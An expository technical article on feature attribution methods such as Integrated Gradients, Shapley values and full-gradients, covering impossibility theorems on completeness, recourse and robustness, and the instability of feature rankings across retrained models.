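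Symmetric monotonicity, in the third row, is more substantial. It compares attributions per unit of change. If one feature's slope is never greater than another's anywhere between baseline and input, its attribution per unit must not be greater either. In the cube the two slopes are equal everywhere, so the attributions per unit must be equal. Integrated Gradients gives 36 per unit to both features, while baseline Shapley values give 34 to x₁ and 46 to x₂. This is a strong objection to baseline Shapley values for someone who thinks of an attribution as an average slope, but not for someone who thinks of it as the effect of switching a feature on. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method, and expect other contexts to favour axioms that exclude Integrated Gradients.

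### Choosing a path for realism

Another argument for the straight line concerns the inputs on which each method runs the model. Baseline Shapley values use hybrid inputs, which are the corners of the box between the baseline and the input. For a photograph and a black baseline, a corner is a mix of real and black pixels, while the straight line passes through darker versions of the same photograph. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* argues that the straight line will almost always stay closer to the training data. In its experiments with missing data, marginal Shapley values could be less consistent than attributions along the straight line.

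The argument is weaker for categorical features. An interpolated applicant who is 40% married is no more realistic than a hybrid of two real applicants, and Integrated Gradients needs a gradient, which ordinary tree ensembles don't have. Even for images, the straight line is only one possible path. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, once the path is fixed, only the path formula satisfies a set of axioms, so the path still has to be chosen.

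Researchers have proposed many paths. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists paths that gradually sharpen a blurred image, paths that stay within the range of a generative model, and Guided Integrated Gradients, which at each step moves the features with the smallest gradients. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that such methods satisfy completeness and implementation invariance, and that symmetry is the only axiom on its list that they may violate.

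Linearity, which that list omits, can also fail. A path method is linear in the model only if the path is the same for every model. In Guided Integrated Gradients, the path depends on the model's gradients, so two models and their sum can each have a different path, and the attributions for the sum need not equal the two models' attributions added together. A path that gradually sharpens a blurred image avoids this problem because it depends only on the image. But along that path a pixel can become brighter than its final value and then darken again, and non-decreasing positivity can then fail.

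## What is lost when attributions must sum to the prediction

Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley values divide a prediction differently, but both satisfy completeness, so their attributions sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. The attributions therefore depend on what the model does at the baseline, which may be far from the input. But people often want to know what the model does close to the input, for instance whether a slightly higher income would raise a loan score. Two theorems show how poorly an attribution that satisfies completeness can answer such questions.

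### One number too few

A linear model with D features has D weights and a constant bias, but a saliency map has only D numbers, one per feature. Srinivas and Fleuret derive their theorem from this mismatch.

Weak dependence is a property of attribution maps for piecewise-linear models, which include all networks built from ReLU units. Such a model splits the input space into regions and computes a linear function w·x + c in each, where the weights w and bias c are specific to the region. Weak dependence requires the attribution map to be the same at every point of a region and to depend only on that region's w and c. The gradient satisfies both conditions because it equals w throughout the region.

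They call their other property completeness, but it is looser than the usual axiom of that name. It requires a fixed rule that recovers the model's output from the map and the input, for every model. In the version with a baseline, the rule may use the maps at both the input and the baseline, and must recover the difference between the model's outputs there. "Recoverability" would be a better name. Every attribution that satisfies the usual completeness axiom is recoverable, because adding up the attributions is such a rule.

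The theorem is worth proving because it uses the looser definition. Under the usual one, a conflict appears even in f(t) = 2t with baseline 0. The attribution must be 2t, which changes with t although the model is linear everywhere. The looser definition allows a constant attribution of 2 here, because a reader who knows both points can multiply the slope by the distance between them to recover the prediction. The theorem shows that such recovery is not possible in general, whatever calculation the reader does with the map.

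1. Within one region, weak dependence makes the map a function of w and c alone. It turns D + 1 numbers into D.
2. Two different linear functions, (w, c) and (w′, c′), must therefore share a map.
3. The recovery rule then gives the same output for both at every x in the region, so w·x + c = w′·x + c′ throughout. Two linear functions that agree on a whole open region are identical, which contradicts step 2.

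Step 2 relies on a condition that the proof leaves out, which is that the map varies continuously with the weights and bias. Without this condition, a map for one feature could interleave the digits of the weight and the bias, so that w = 0.35 and c = 0.72 become the single number 0.3752. A reader could recover both values from that number, though it would not be an explanation in any ordinary sense. No continuous map can encode both values this way, so the theorem holds once the condition is added.

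With a baseline, there are also two exceptions in which the gradient is enough to recover the difference in outputs. Either the input and the baseline lie on the same linear piece, so subtracting the outputs cancels the bias, or the network has no biases.

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, so it cannot satisfy weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a model that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). Srinivas and Fleuret call it counter-intuitive that the ranking of the features reverses even though all three inputs lie in the same region, where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂.

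It looks less so if one writes the model as a sum. The function

[ x₁ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) ] + [ 3x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1) ]

agrees with theirs in both regions, and the two brackets equal 10 and 6 at (4, 4), and 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). Any method that satisfies completeness and separability would give these numbers for the sum. They are correct as contributions since the baseline and misleading only to someone who reads them as slopes. Unfortunately a heat map has no label to prevent that.

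### Giving the bias its own share

The smallest repair is to report one more number. Within a region, w and c together never change, and they recover the output exactly. Srinivas and Fleuret propose something more detailed, which they call full-gradients. It divides the constant c among all the biases inside the network. For a ReLU network with biases b₁, …, b_F,

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ.

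In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by any positive k multiplies the output by k, so f(kx) = k·f(x). This implies that the output equals the sum of each input feature times its gradient. A bias behaves like a weight on an extra input that is always 1, so the same identity holds for networks with biases if the sum also includes each bias times its gradient.

The output of the earlier network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x, while full-gradients assign it all to the outer constant. At x = 0.5, where the output is 0.5, full-gradients assign 0.5 to x, 1 to the outer constant and −1 to the constant inside the ReLU. Full-gradients need no baseline, which Srinivas and Fleuret count as an advantage.

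The drawback is that the list of shares is long and depends on how someone wrote the network. A network can compute x + 1 with a single bias of 1, or with two biases of 3 and −2, and the second version has two large opposing shares instead of one small one. Networks that compute the same function can therefore get different explanations, at least for the bias terms. These terms are more than a minor correction. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that the implicit biases of practical networks, such as the running averages in batch normalisation, are often much larger than the explicit ones.

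For image classifiers, FullGrad adds the bias terms back onto the pixels to make a picture. This map has one number per pixel, so the theorem applies to it, as the FullGrad paper acknowledges, but it still did well in two tests. Blackening the pixels that FullGrad ranked least important in ImageNet photographs changed the classifier's output less than blackening those chosen by the other methods. In a smaller image collection, removing the pixels ranked most important and retraining reduced accuracy most when FullGrad chose the pixels. On a third task, turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, the standard version did poorly because it discards signs, and a version that keeps them did much better. The best way to compress the full list into a picture thus depends on the use, and no compression has both properties.

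### Testing whether a user can infer the model's behaviour

Most users look at an attribution map to answer some question about the model, and never try to recover an output from the map. Bilodeau and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) treat answering such a question as a statistical test.

The user picks an input x, a feature j and a distance δ, and wants to know how the model behaves as feature j varies between xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ. For recourse, the user asks whether the output rises or falls with the feature. For spurious features, such as a watermark that an image classifier should ignore, the user asks whether the output stays flat or varies by some meaningful amount. One answer is the null hypothesis and the other is the alternative. The user sees only the model's attributions and may use any rule, including a randomized one, to decide whether to reject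 the null hypothesis.

Specificity is the probability of not rejecting when the null hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting when the alternative is true. Each refers to the least favourable model in its class, so a high value is a guarantee that holds for every model. A perfect test has 1 for both. Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects with probability 0.3 has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, and every such coin toss makes the two add up to 1. The theorem states that for any method satisfying completeness and separability, and for any rule,

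specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The result requires a class of models rich enough to contain, for any behaviour near x, models that share that behaviour but differ further away. Piecewise-linear functions suffice, so ReLU networks qualify. The result also requires the baseline to put some of its weight outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

### The proof

Start with a model that uses only feature j. Separability and completeness together fix that feature's attribution at

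φⱼ = f(xⱼ) − E[ f(Xⱼ) ],

where Xⱼ comes from the baseline distribution. There is no freedom left. The attribution depends on the output at the input and on the average output over the baseline, and it involves the behaviour near x only so far as the baseline has weight there. One can therefore leave the model alone near x and bend it further out until the average, and with it the attribution, takes any chosen value. In an additive model, one can do this for every feature separately.

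We can modify a model for which the null hypothesis is true and one for which the alternative is true so that they have the same attributions. The user's rule then receives the same attributions in both cases, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability, h. Specificity is therefore at most 1 − h and sensitivity at most h, so their sum is at most 1.

If a model f has only one feature, the input is 0, and the baseline is the single point 2, then the feature's attribution is f(0) − f(2).

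| Model | Near t = 0 | Slope at 0 | f(2) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t up to 1, then 2 − t | Rises | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −t up to 1, then t − 2 | Falls | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 everywhere | Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t everywhere | Rises | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| t up to 1, then 4 − 3t | Rises | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The first three models each behave differently near the input, but all get an attribution of 0. A zero attribution therefore doesn't establish that the model ignores a feature, even locally. Conversely, the first, fourth and fifth models are identical up to t = 1, but their attributions are 0, −2 and 2.

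The inequality requires only one pair of models with equal attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a stronger result, because their construction can combine any attribution with any local behaviour. If outputs must stay between 0 and 1, as probabilities do, a model's behaviour far from the input can change an attribution only by a limited amount. The inequality still holds, because we can scale down the outputs of the first three models and centre them on 0.5.

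The proof that SHAP has both properties covers the marginal version, including the case of a single baseline. Conditional Shapley values fail separability when features are correlated, as the credit they give to unused features shows, so the theorem doesn't formally apply to them there. They still have the same problem, because with a single feature there can be no correlation between features, and conditional values give exactly the attributions in the table.

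### Random models and trained networks

Perhaps such pairs are rare among the models people actually use. Bilodeau and colleagues take up this possibility in two ways.

First, they prove an average-case result, that a randomly drawn model's attribution has the wrong sign with probability between 1/4 and 1/2. A simple example gives the same range. The model has n straight pieces of equal length between the baseline and an input above it, and each piece's slope is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0. The attribution has the sign of the average slope, but the user asks about the slope of the last piece. The two signs differ with probability arccos(1/√n)/π, which is 1/4 for two pieces, about 0.40 for ten, and approaches 1/2 as n grows.

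The proposition's bound needs a condition that its statement omits, because the proof assumes the baseline has mean zero. Without this condition the bound can fail badly. In one simple case with the baseline fixed at 0.8, the attribution has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time. The piecewise linear construction suggests why the baseline's position matters, since a baseline on the same piece as the input never gives the wrong sign. So the proposition does not support a general claim that attributions have the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

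Second, they ran experiments in which they trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, explained 20 examples, and turned the attributions into tests by trying 40 thresholds. The data sets included a table of wine-quality measurements, used for the recourse question, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, used for spurious features. They found the true answers by examining the networks themselves. For both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the pairs of sensitivity and specificity lay near the diagonal line that corresponds to guessing.

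Accuracy alone could have hidden this result. If the outputs of nine out of ten networks rise with some feature, a user who always answers "rises" is right 90% of the time without looking at an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues note that accuracy in their experiments can exceed one half for this reason without being better than guessing.

These experiments show that the failure isn't confined to functions drawn for a proof. They matter more than the average-case proposition because the networks came from ordinary training and nobody built them to defeat the test. But the experiments are narrower than the theorem. Thresholds are a crude way to use an attribution, and testing ten networks per data set could miss a modest advantage over guessing.

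### The axioms do not contradict each other

The proof starts with a method that has both properties and derives what a user can infer from its output. Caraker and colleagues and Sarpong and Commey are therefore wrong to read the theorem as a conflict between axioms, because if no method could have both properties, the theorem would not apply to any method.

Sarpong and Commey also conclude that disagreement among attribution methods is mathematically unavoidable, but the theorem can't support that either. All the models in its proof are additive, and on an additive model every method that satisfies completeness and separability gives the same attributions if the baseline is the same. The user is therefore misled by attributions that all these methods share. Methods differ in how they handle interactions and in their choice of baseline or value function, which are separate issues from the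 one in the proof.

Dropping completeness allows a better local method but does not guarantee one. For example, a method that gives every feature zero satisfies separability and violates completeness, but it is useless for every question. A designer who mistakenly believes that two axioms conflict will drop one and expect that to solve the problem.

Caraker and colleagues also write that none of the earlier impossibility results offers a constructive resolution, but Srinivas and Fleuret propose full-gradients, and Bilodeau and colleagues propose evaluating the model directly.

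### How much weight the worst case deserves

The theorem's proof needs a rich class of models, and a lender's model may come from a class too restricted for the proof to apply. For example, the lender may have forced the score to only rise or only fall as income increases. A nonzero attribution for income then reveals which, provided one knows whether the applicant's income is above or below the baseline. If the model is linear, dividing a feature's attribution by its distance from the baseline gives the exact slope.

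The objection is sound, but it helps only users who know that the constraint holds. A single bend can cause the trouble, even in an additive model, the kind for which attribution is supposed to be easiest. Someone who sees only the attributions can't tell whether the model has such a bend.

The other assumption suggests an easier remedy, which is to choose a baseline that matches the question. For one feature, the attribution compares the model's outputs at two points, and it describes the difference between them correctly. Suppose an applicant could earn 5 thousand more, and the lender uses the same applicant with that higher income as the baseline. Baseline Shapley values and Integrated Gradients then assign the whole difference in score to income, and reversing its sign gives the exact effect of the raise. The theorem is a problem when someone compares the applicant with a distant baseline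 and then draws conclusions about nearby changes, though most people do use these methods that way.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) take up the sceptic's point in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They ask what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the prediction and the model's class. They start with all the models in the class that make the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also have received the observed explanation. They count the explanation as informative if the remaining set has lower Rademacher complexity than the starting set, meaning that its models are less able to fit random labels on randomly drawn data points.

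By this measure, gradients also fail if the class contains all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. One can always alter such a function in a tiny neighbourhood of the input to give it any gradient there, without changing its value at any of the sampled points. Gradients become informative if the class limits how steep its functions are and how fast their slopes change.

Marginal Shapley values depend on much more of the input space, yet they fail for decision trees of unlimited depth. For features with a continuous distribution, the attributions at x depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with x. Random data points almost never do, so a deep enough tree can fit all the sampled points with leaves small enough to exclude every point that shares a coordinate with x. It can then use the rest of the space to produce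 the required attributions. The argument also works for additive models built from deep trees, which agrees with Bilodeau and colleagues' findings. For trees with a fixed maximum depth, Shapley values are informative once the sample of points is large enough.

That positive result is weaker than it sounds, because the proof uses only the sum of the attributions. By completeness, subtracting this sum from the prediction gives the model's average output, which rules out some shallow trees. A developer could have disclosed that average as a single number. Shapley values therefore pass the test here because of completeness, but the proof does not show that the division among the features, which is what the user wanted, is informative.

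Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations are meaningless unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable around the input. "Meaningless" is too strong, because their framework measures information about the whole model, while an applicant may care about only one comparison. Trained tree ensembles also have depth limits, although knowing that a limit is 20 levels may not narrow down the possible models much. Their advice that developers disclose the constraints a model obeys is still good, because users could then draw conclusions that the attributions alone can't support.

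### When gradients do better

Bilodeau and colleagues show that plain gradients, which do not satisfy completeness, can succeed on local questions where complete methods fail. In the table of one-feature models, the slope at 0 correctly separates the rising, falling and flat cases. Curvature determines how far from the input such an answer remains valid. If the slope changes by at most β per unit, a slope at x with magnitude greater than βδ keeps its sign from x − δ to x + δ.

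Without a limit of this kind, a gradient can be worse than a complete attribution. Take f(t) = t + 0.001·sin(5000t), a straight line with tiny ripples. At t = π/5000, which is about 0.0006, the slope is −4, although the function rises by almost exactly 1 per unit over any distance large enough to matter. With the baseline at 2, the attribution at this point is about −2. Dividing it by the displacement from the baseline, also about −2, gives the correct average slope of 1. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients carry no information, in their sense, about the whole class of such rippled lines.

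Gradients therefore suit questions about how very small input changes affect a smooth model's output, while complete attributions suit comparisons with the baseline. Neither suits an applicant who can earn 5 thousand more and wants to know how that would change the prediction, unless someone has chosen the baseline for that purpose.

### Running the model instead

For that applicant, the lender can score the application twice, once as it is and once with the higher income. Two evaluations settle the question, with no axioms and no assumption about the model's shape. This is the direct approach that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once a user has defined the question. (The separate demand that recourse explanations also be robust raises difficulties of its own.)

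A question about a whole range takes more evaluations. Suppose the lender wants to know whether any change in income of up to 10 thousand in either direction would move the score by at least 5 points, and knows that the score never changes by more than 5 points per thousand. If the score moves by 5 points at some income, it must also differ from the original score at every income less than a thousand away from that one. Trying incomes at intervals of one thousand therefore can't miss the effect, and takes 21 evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a version of this result for randomly chosen evaluations. The random test has a specificity of 1, because a flat model never shows a difference, and its chance of missing a real effect shrinks exponentially with the number of evaluations.

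This guarantee relies on a known limit to how fast the score can change, which the impossibility theorem does not assume. Adding the same limit would not help a complete attribution, because the three models with zero attribution in the table never have a slope steeper than 1 in either direction.

Direct evaluation requires access to the model, so an applicant has to rely on the lender to run it. The user also has to decide which other features change along with the one being tested. Raising income while holding every other feature fixed may produce an applicant who could not exist, and the model's output for that applicant may be as arbitrary as the outputs that marginal Shapley values average over. The user must also choose the feature and the range in advance, which is awkward for someone who doesn't know where to look.

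The number of evaluations needed also grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. A grid with 21 values for each of five features has about four million points. Random search has the same difficulty, which gets worse if the peak change in output lies at the edge of the range. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example that needs 20,000 evaluations, provided the peak is not at the edge. If the peak is at a corner of the range for k features, only 1/2ᵏ of its surroundings lie within the range, so random search may need roughly 2ᵏ times as many evaluations.

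## Explanations that change with the input or with retraining

Rescoring an application helps only an applicant who already has a change in mind. Anyone else needs an explanation that suggests what to change, and it should do so reliably. Reliability can mean robustness or stability under retraining. An explanation is robust if, for a fixed model, a small change in the input changes the attribution only a little. It is stable under retraining if, for a fixed input, retraining the model with another random seed leaves the attribution, or the ranking of the features, unchanged.

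An explanation method can be robust to changes in the input without being stable under retraining, and vice versa. The gradient of a linear model is the same for every applicant, so it is perfectly robust to changes in the input. But if the training program samples the data at random, retraining with another seed may shift weight from one feature to another. A deterministic training program always returns the same model, but that model's explanations can still differ sharply between two nearly identical applicants.

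### Attributions as directions

Fokkema and colleagues read an attribution as advice about which way to move: raise the features with positive numbers and lower those with negative ones, in those proportions. They assume that a person at x can move a distance of at most δ, perhaps under further constraints, such as being unable to change their age. A utility function specifies which results would satisfy the person, for example acceptance, or a credit score at least 20 points higher. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever some satisfactory point lies within reach of x,

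φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some satisfactory y within reach.

This definition is lenient. The attribution can have any length, any one of several good directions will do, and someone with no options may receive any attribution. The robustness requirement is lenient too, because φ only has to be continuous in x, however steeply it changes. Either property is easy to achieve alone. An attribution that points to the nearest satisfactory input always gives recourse, and one that is the same for everyone is continuous.

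They prove that for every δ there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. The result holds for any utility function that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the move, except in trivial cases, such as when nobody can ever be satisfied.

### Why the attribution has to jump

A researcher's failure to get a profile picture past the automatic check for a Dutch railway card inspired an example about contrast. Suppose the check accepts a picture if the person is clearly lighter or clearly darker than the background. Let x be the difference in brightness. The check accepts the picture if |x| is at least 1, and the user can change x by at most 1.

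A user at x = 0.3 can reach 1 but not −1, so the attribution must be positive there, as it must be everywhere between 0 and 1. Between −1 and 0 it must be negative. At 0 the user can reach either 1 or −1, so the attribution may have either sign, but it can't be zero. A continuous function that is negative to the left of 0 and positive to the right must be zero at 0, so the attribution is discontinuous at 0.

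For this model, the conflict depends on how far users can move. If δ is less than 1, users near 0 have no options, and φ(x) = x satisfies both requirements. If δ is 2 or more, every user can succeed by moving right, so φ(x) = 1 works. The conflict exists only for δ between those values. The theorem holds for every δ because its proof builds a different model for each one.

The problem is more persistent in other models. For f(x) = x² and a user who wants to raise the output by at least 1, it arises whenever δ is at least 1. With δ = 2, both directions work between −3/4 and 3/4, only moving right works above that range, and only moving left works below it. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, for a single feature, this kind of partial overlap determines whether a continuous attribution with recourse can exist. Leaving aside people already satisfied, such an attribution exists exactly when everyone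 with an option can be assigned to "left" or "right" without the two groups touching.

The same conflict can arise in a model that doesn't reward opposite extremes, even one where higher income or savings never hurt anyone. Suppose a lender accepts anyone whose income or savings, on some suitable scale, reach 1, and an applicant falls short by exactly δ on both. Raising either one alone by δ is enough, but splitting that increase between them is not. Someone with the same income and slightly lower savings can succeed only through income, while someone with the same savings and slightly lower income can succeed only through savings. For every δ, a continuous attribution would therefore have to be zero for the original applicant, which the definition forbids.

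### How common methods fail

Some methods fail because their attributions are continuous. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over randomly perturbed copies of the input. For f(x) = x², it gives 2x, which is zero at x = 0 even though moving x in either direction would increase the output.

With a single feature and a fixed baseline b, Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley values both give f(x) − f(b). If the picture check computes |x| and the baseline is 0, the attribution is |x|. A user at −0.5 who follows its positive sign moves right, where acceptance is 1.5 away, instead of left, where it is 0.5 away. Fokkema and colleagues give a similar example for Integrated Gradients, with f(x) = e^(−x²), baseline 0 and a user who wants to lower the output by some factor. The attribution is negative everywhere except at 0, so it points left even for users with x > δ, who can lower the output only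 by moving right.

Much of this failure comes from reading the attribution as a direction, which Integrated Gradients does not guarantee. Dividing the attribution by the displacement x − b gives the average slope between baseline and input. In the e^(−x²) example, moving against that slope is correct on both sides of 0, which leaves only the failure at 0 itself, and no continuous method can avoid that.

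Fokkema and colleagues also tested SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs around an input. They made 53 greyscale profile pictures and a check that computes the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and of the background. For one rejected picture, in which the two averages are equal, LIME with hand-drawn regions gave every pixel the same large positive number, SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative one, and the gradient methods gave zeros. None of these attributions provides recourse, since changing the brightness of every pixel equally leaves the contrast unchanged. For another rejected picture, the gradient methods and an automatic version of LIME provided recourse. The test illustrates what a failure looks like, but it can't establish how common failures are because it uses a made-up check on variants of one icon.

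Nearest counterfactuals, which point to the closest satisfactory input, fail in the other way, because their advice changes abruptly between some nearby inputs. If a model accepts everything outside a circle, the advice for each person inside it is to move straight outwards. At the centre all directions are equally good, so whichever one is chosen differs sharply from the advice given to some people close by.

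### Ways around the conflict

For a user who wants acceptance and has no constraints, both properties can be achieved if the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs contains only accepted inputs. The nearest accepted input is then unique and moves continuously with x. Linear models and all continuous concave models have convex accepted sets, but the rule about income or savings does not.

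Fokkema and colleagues extend this result to other goals, provided that the set of satisfactory inputs changes smoothly with x and the nearest one is always unique. In one of their examples, a user wants to double an output of e^(b‖x‖), where b is positive and the input 0 is excluded. This example satisfies the theorem's conditions but gives little practical robustness. With one feature, people at −0.001 and 0.001 still get opposite advice, and the attribution is continuous only because 0 is excluded.

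They make a related objection to tolerating jumps at exceptional points. Such points may have zero probability, but everyone near one has a close neighbour who gets very different advice, and in extreme cases everyone is near one.

A more promising remedy is to report every direction that works. In the picture example with δ = 1.5, users between −0.5 and 0.5 would see both options and users beyond 0.5 would see only "right", so nobody's advice reverses. An option still disappears suddenly at 0.5, so this set of directions is continuous only in a weak sense that permits such losses. Another remedy is to change the features. "Increase the contrast" is good advice for every rejected picture, but the user has to work out how to do it.

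If no remedy is available, Fokkema and colleagues would keep recourse and give up robustness. This seems right for someone who wants a different decision, because consistent advice is no use to them if following it doesn't change the decision.

### Rankings that reverse on retraining

Retraining can change an explanation even when the input stays the same. With the two coins that always land the same way, a random seed could determine whether training returns f = x₁ or g = x₂, and therefore which coin ranks first by marginal Shapley value.

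Caraker and colleagues study such reversals in global importance, which is typically the size of a feature's attribution averaged over many inputs. They define three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j is more important in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is total if it orders every pair of features. (They call this "complete".)

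The impossibility follows quickly from an assumption called the Rashomon property, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts. The assumption is that, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, there is a model f in which j is more important and a model f′ in which k is.

1. A total ranking puts one of the features above the other. Suppose it puts j above k.
2. A stable ranking does the same for f′.
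3. But k is more important in f′, so a faithful ranking must put k above j, which is a contradiction.

Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. This leaves no doubt that the conclusion follows, so the definitions deserve more attention than the proof.

Under their definition of faithfulness, the first step is unnecessary. A ranking faithful to f must put j above k, and one faithful to f′ must put k above j, so no stable ranking can be faithful to both. Allowing ties doesn't help, because a tie is unfaithful to both models. Their slogan "pick two" therefore fails for one of the three pairs, faithfulness and stability.

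The slogan becomes correct if faithfulness only forbids ranking j above k when k is more important. A tie then contradicts neither model, any two of the properties are compatible, and the proof above works as written. Caraker and colleagues switch to this weaker reading when they evaluate their remedy, since they count a tie as having no unfaithfulness.

### When equally good models disagree

Under either definition, the theorem follows almost directly from its assumption, because no single ranking can match two models that rank the features differently. When training produces such models is an empirical question.

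Caraker and colleagues answer it with a symmetry argument. Suppose that swapping two features leaves the data distribution unchanged. Swapping their roles in a model then produces another model with the same expected accuracy but with the two features' importances exchanged. If the importances differ, the two models rank the features in opposite orders.

This argument doesn't require the features to be correlated. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂, where both features have variance 1 and correlation ρ. The model (1 + c)x₁ + (1 − c)x₂ has a mean squared error of 2c²(1 − ρ). Changing the sign of c reverses the ranking without changing the error, even for independent features. A higher ρ allows a larger difference in importance for the same error. If we tolerate an error of 0.05, one feature can be about 1.4 times as important as the other when they are independent, and 3 times as important at ρ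 = 0.9.

The abstract's claim that ranking correlated pairs "reduces to a coin flip" is true only of correlated features that are also about equally important. In a breast cancer data set with 30 features, the "worst perimeter" and "worst area" of cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and almost the same importance, and their order reversed in 48% of comparisons. Two other features with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance reversed in only 2%. In a data set of 32,581 Lending Club loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

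The reversals also require a source of randomness. Without random sampling of rows or columns, the boosting program XGBoost returned the same ranking for all 50 seeds. Training on different random 80% samples of the breast cancer data made 45 pairs unstable again. A company can therefore make its ranking reproducible by fixing its seed, but only as long as its data stay the same.

### The predicted ratio for gradient boosting

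Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. If the first tree splits on feature j, it uses up much of the signal that j shares with k. Feature j leaves only a fraction 1 − ρ² of k's variance unexplained. Caraker and colleagues assume that, over T trees, the model splits T/(2 − ρ²) times on j and (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²) times on k, and that importance is proportional to the number of splits. The importance of j is then 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of k, or about 5.3 times at ρ = 0.9.

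The proof consists of dividing one assumed count by the other, so its value depends on whether the counts are realistic. The measured ratios of split counts are mostly far from the formula:

| Tree depth | Ratio at ρ = 0.3 | Ratio at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 |
| Formula | 1.10 | 5.26 |

The formula can reasonably be corrected for trees with a single split. One split of a normally distributed feature captures at most 2/π (about 64%) of its variance, and multiplying ρ² by this share lowers the prediction at ρ = 0.9 to about 2.1. No such correction explains the ratio for trees of depth 10, which is already above 2 when the correlation is weak. Caraker and colleagues describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

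Their claim about the lasso is harder to defend. They write that it keeps one feature from each correlated group and drops the others, so the ratio is infinite at any positive correlation. That can happen when columns are identical. But for x₁ + x₂ with a correlation below 1, the lasso's population objective has a single minimizer, which by symmetry gives both features the same coefficient.

### How common is the problem?

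Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted models on each of 77 public data sets and examined pairs of features with a correlation stronger than 0.5. They counted a data set as unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. By this measure, 52 data sets (68%) were unstable.

This is good evidence that reversals are widespread, but it doesn't support the paper's opening statement that the most important feature changes in 68% of data sets. A data set counts if any two features switch order, even two that hardly matter. Data sets with more features have more chances to count, and the rate rises from 35% for those with fewer than 20 features to 93% for those with 20 or more.

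The true share of unstable data sets could be higher or lower than 68%. Caraker and colleagues call that figure a lower bound because testing 20 models would miss about two thirds of the pairs whose true rate of disagreement is exactly 10%. But by the same calculation, a pair with a true rate of only 5% has a 7.5% chance of being counted. If a data set had 30 such pairs and they behaved independently, at least one would be counted about 90% of the time.

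Errors in computing SHAP explain little of the instability, at least for neural networks. When Caraker and colleagues recomputed Kernel SHAP 20 times for one network, 47 of 435 feature pairs were unstable, compared with 380 across 20 separately trained networks.

### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed remedy, DASH, is to train perhaps 25 models and average each feature's global importance across them. If two features are exactly interchangeable, their expected importances are equal, so the averages approach a tie. DASH changes the explanation but not the deployed model.

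However, averaging a finite number of models almost never produces an exact tie. In a test on synthetic data, averaging 25 models cut reversals from 16–19% to 3–4%, but it still put all 40 pairs in a definite order. The ties come from a separate statistical test, which treats two features as tied if the average difference between them is less than 1.96 standard errors. Such a tie means these models couldn't separate the features, but more models might.

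Averaging models can be slow to reduce reversals, as in the breast cancer data. For worst perimeter and worst area, the reversal rate was 45% for both single models and averages of 10, 30% for averages of 25, and zero for averages of 50. But the experiment used only 50 models, so the rate probably fell to zero because every average of 50 used the same models. The paper's formula calls for about 120 models to reduce the error rate for this pair to 5%.

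Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, had already shown how averaging can hide disagreement. They trained five neural networks on data in which x₁ and x₂ play identical roles, and explained a point where both have the same value. The average attributions were 3.90 for x₁ and 4.65 for x₂, which suggests a difference that doesn't exist. Four networks ranked x₂ higher, and the one that disagreed was the second most accurate.

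The method therefore reports only what holds in all good models. In this example, x₁ and x₂ each rank above x₃, with no order between them, and the irrelevant x₄ drops out because its sign differs across the networks. The result is a partial order that is stable across the chosen models and consistent with each of them. Every comparison it contains provably holds in the averaged ranking as well, so the method only removes claims from that ranking.

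For some model classes, including additive models and kernel ridge regression, agreement can be checked across every model whose error is below a chosen limit, without training each one. In an example on house prices, the limit allowed 200 dollars of extra error. For the cheapest house, the models agreed on the importance of overall quality and first-floor area but not on the sign of the effect of having no garage, so the explanation left the garage out. The choice of limit matters a great deal, because a comparison is dropped if even one model within the limit disagrees, and if the limit is too loose, no comparisons remain.

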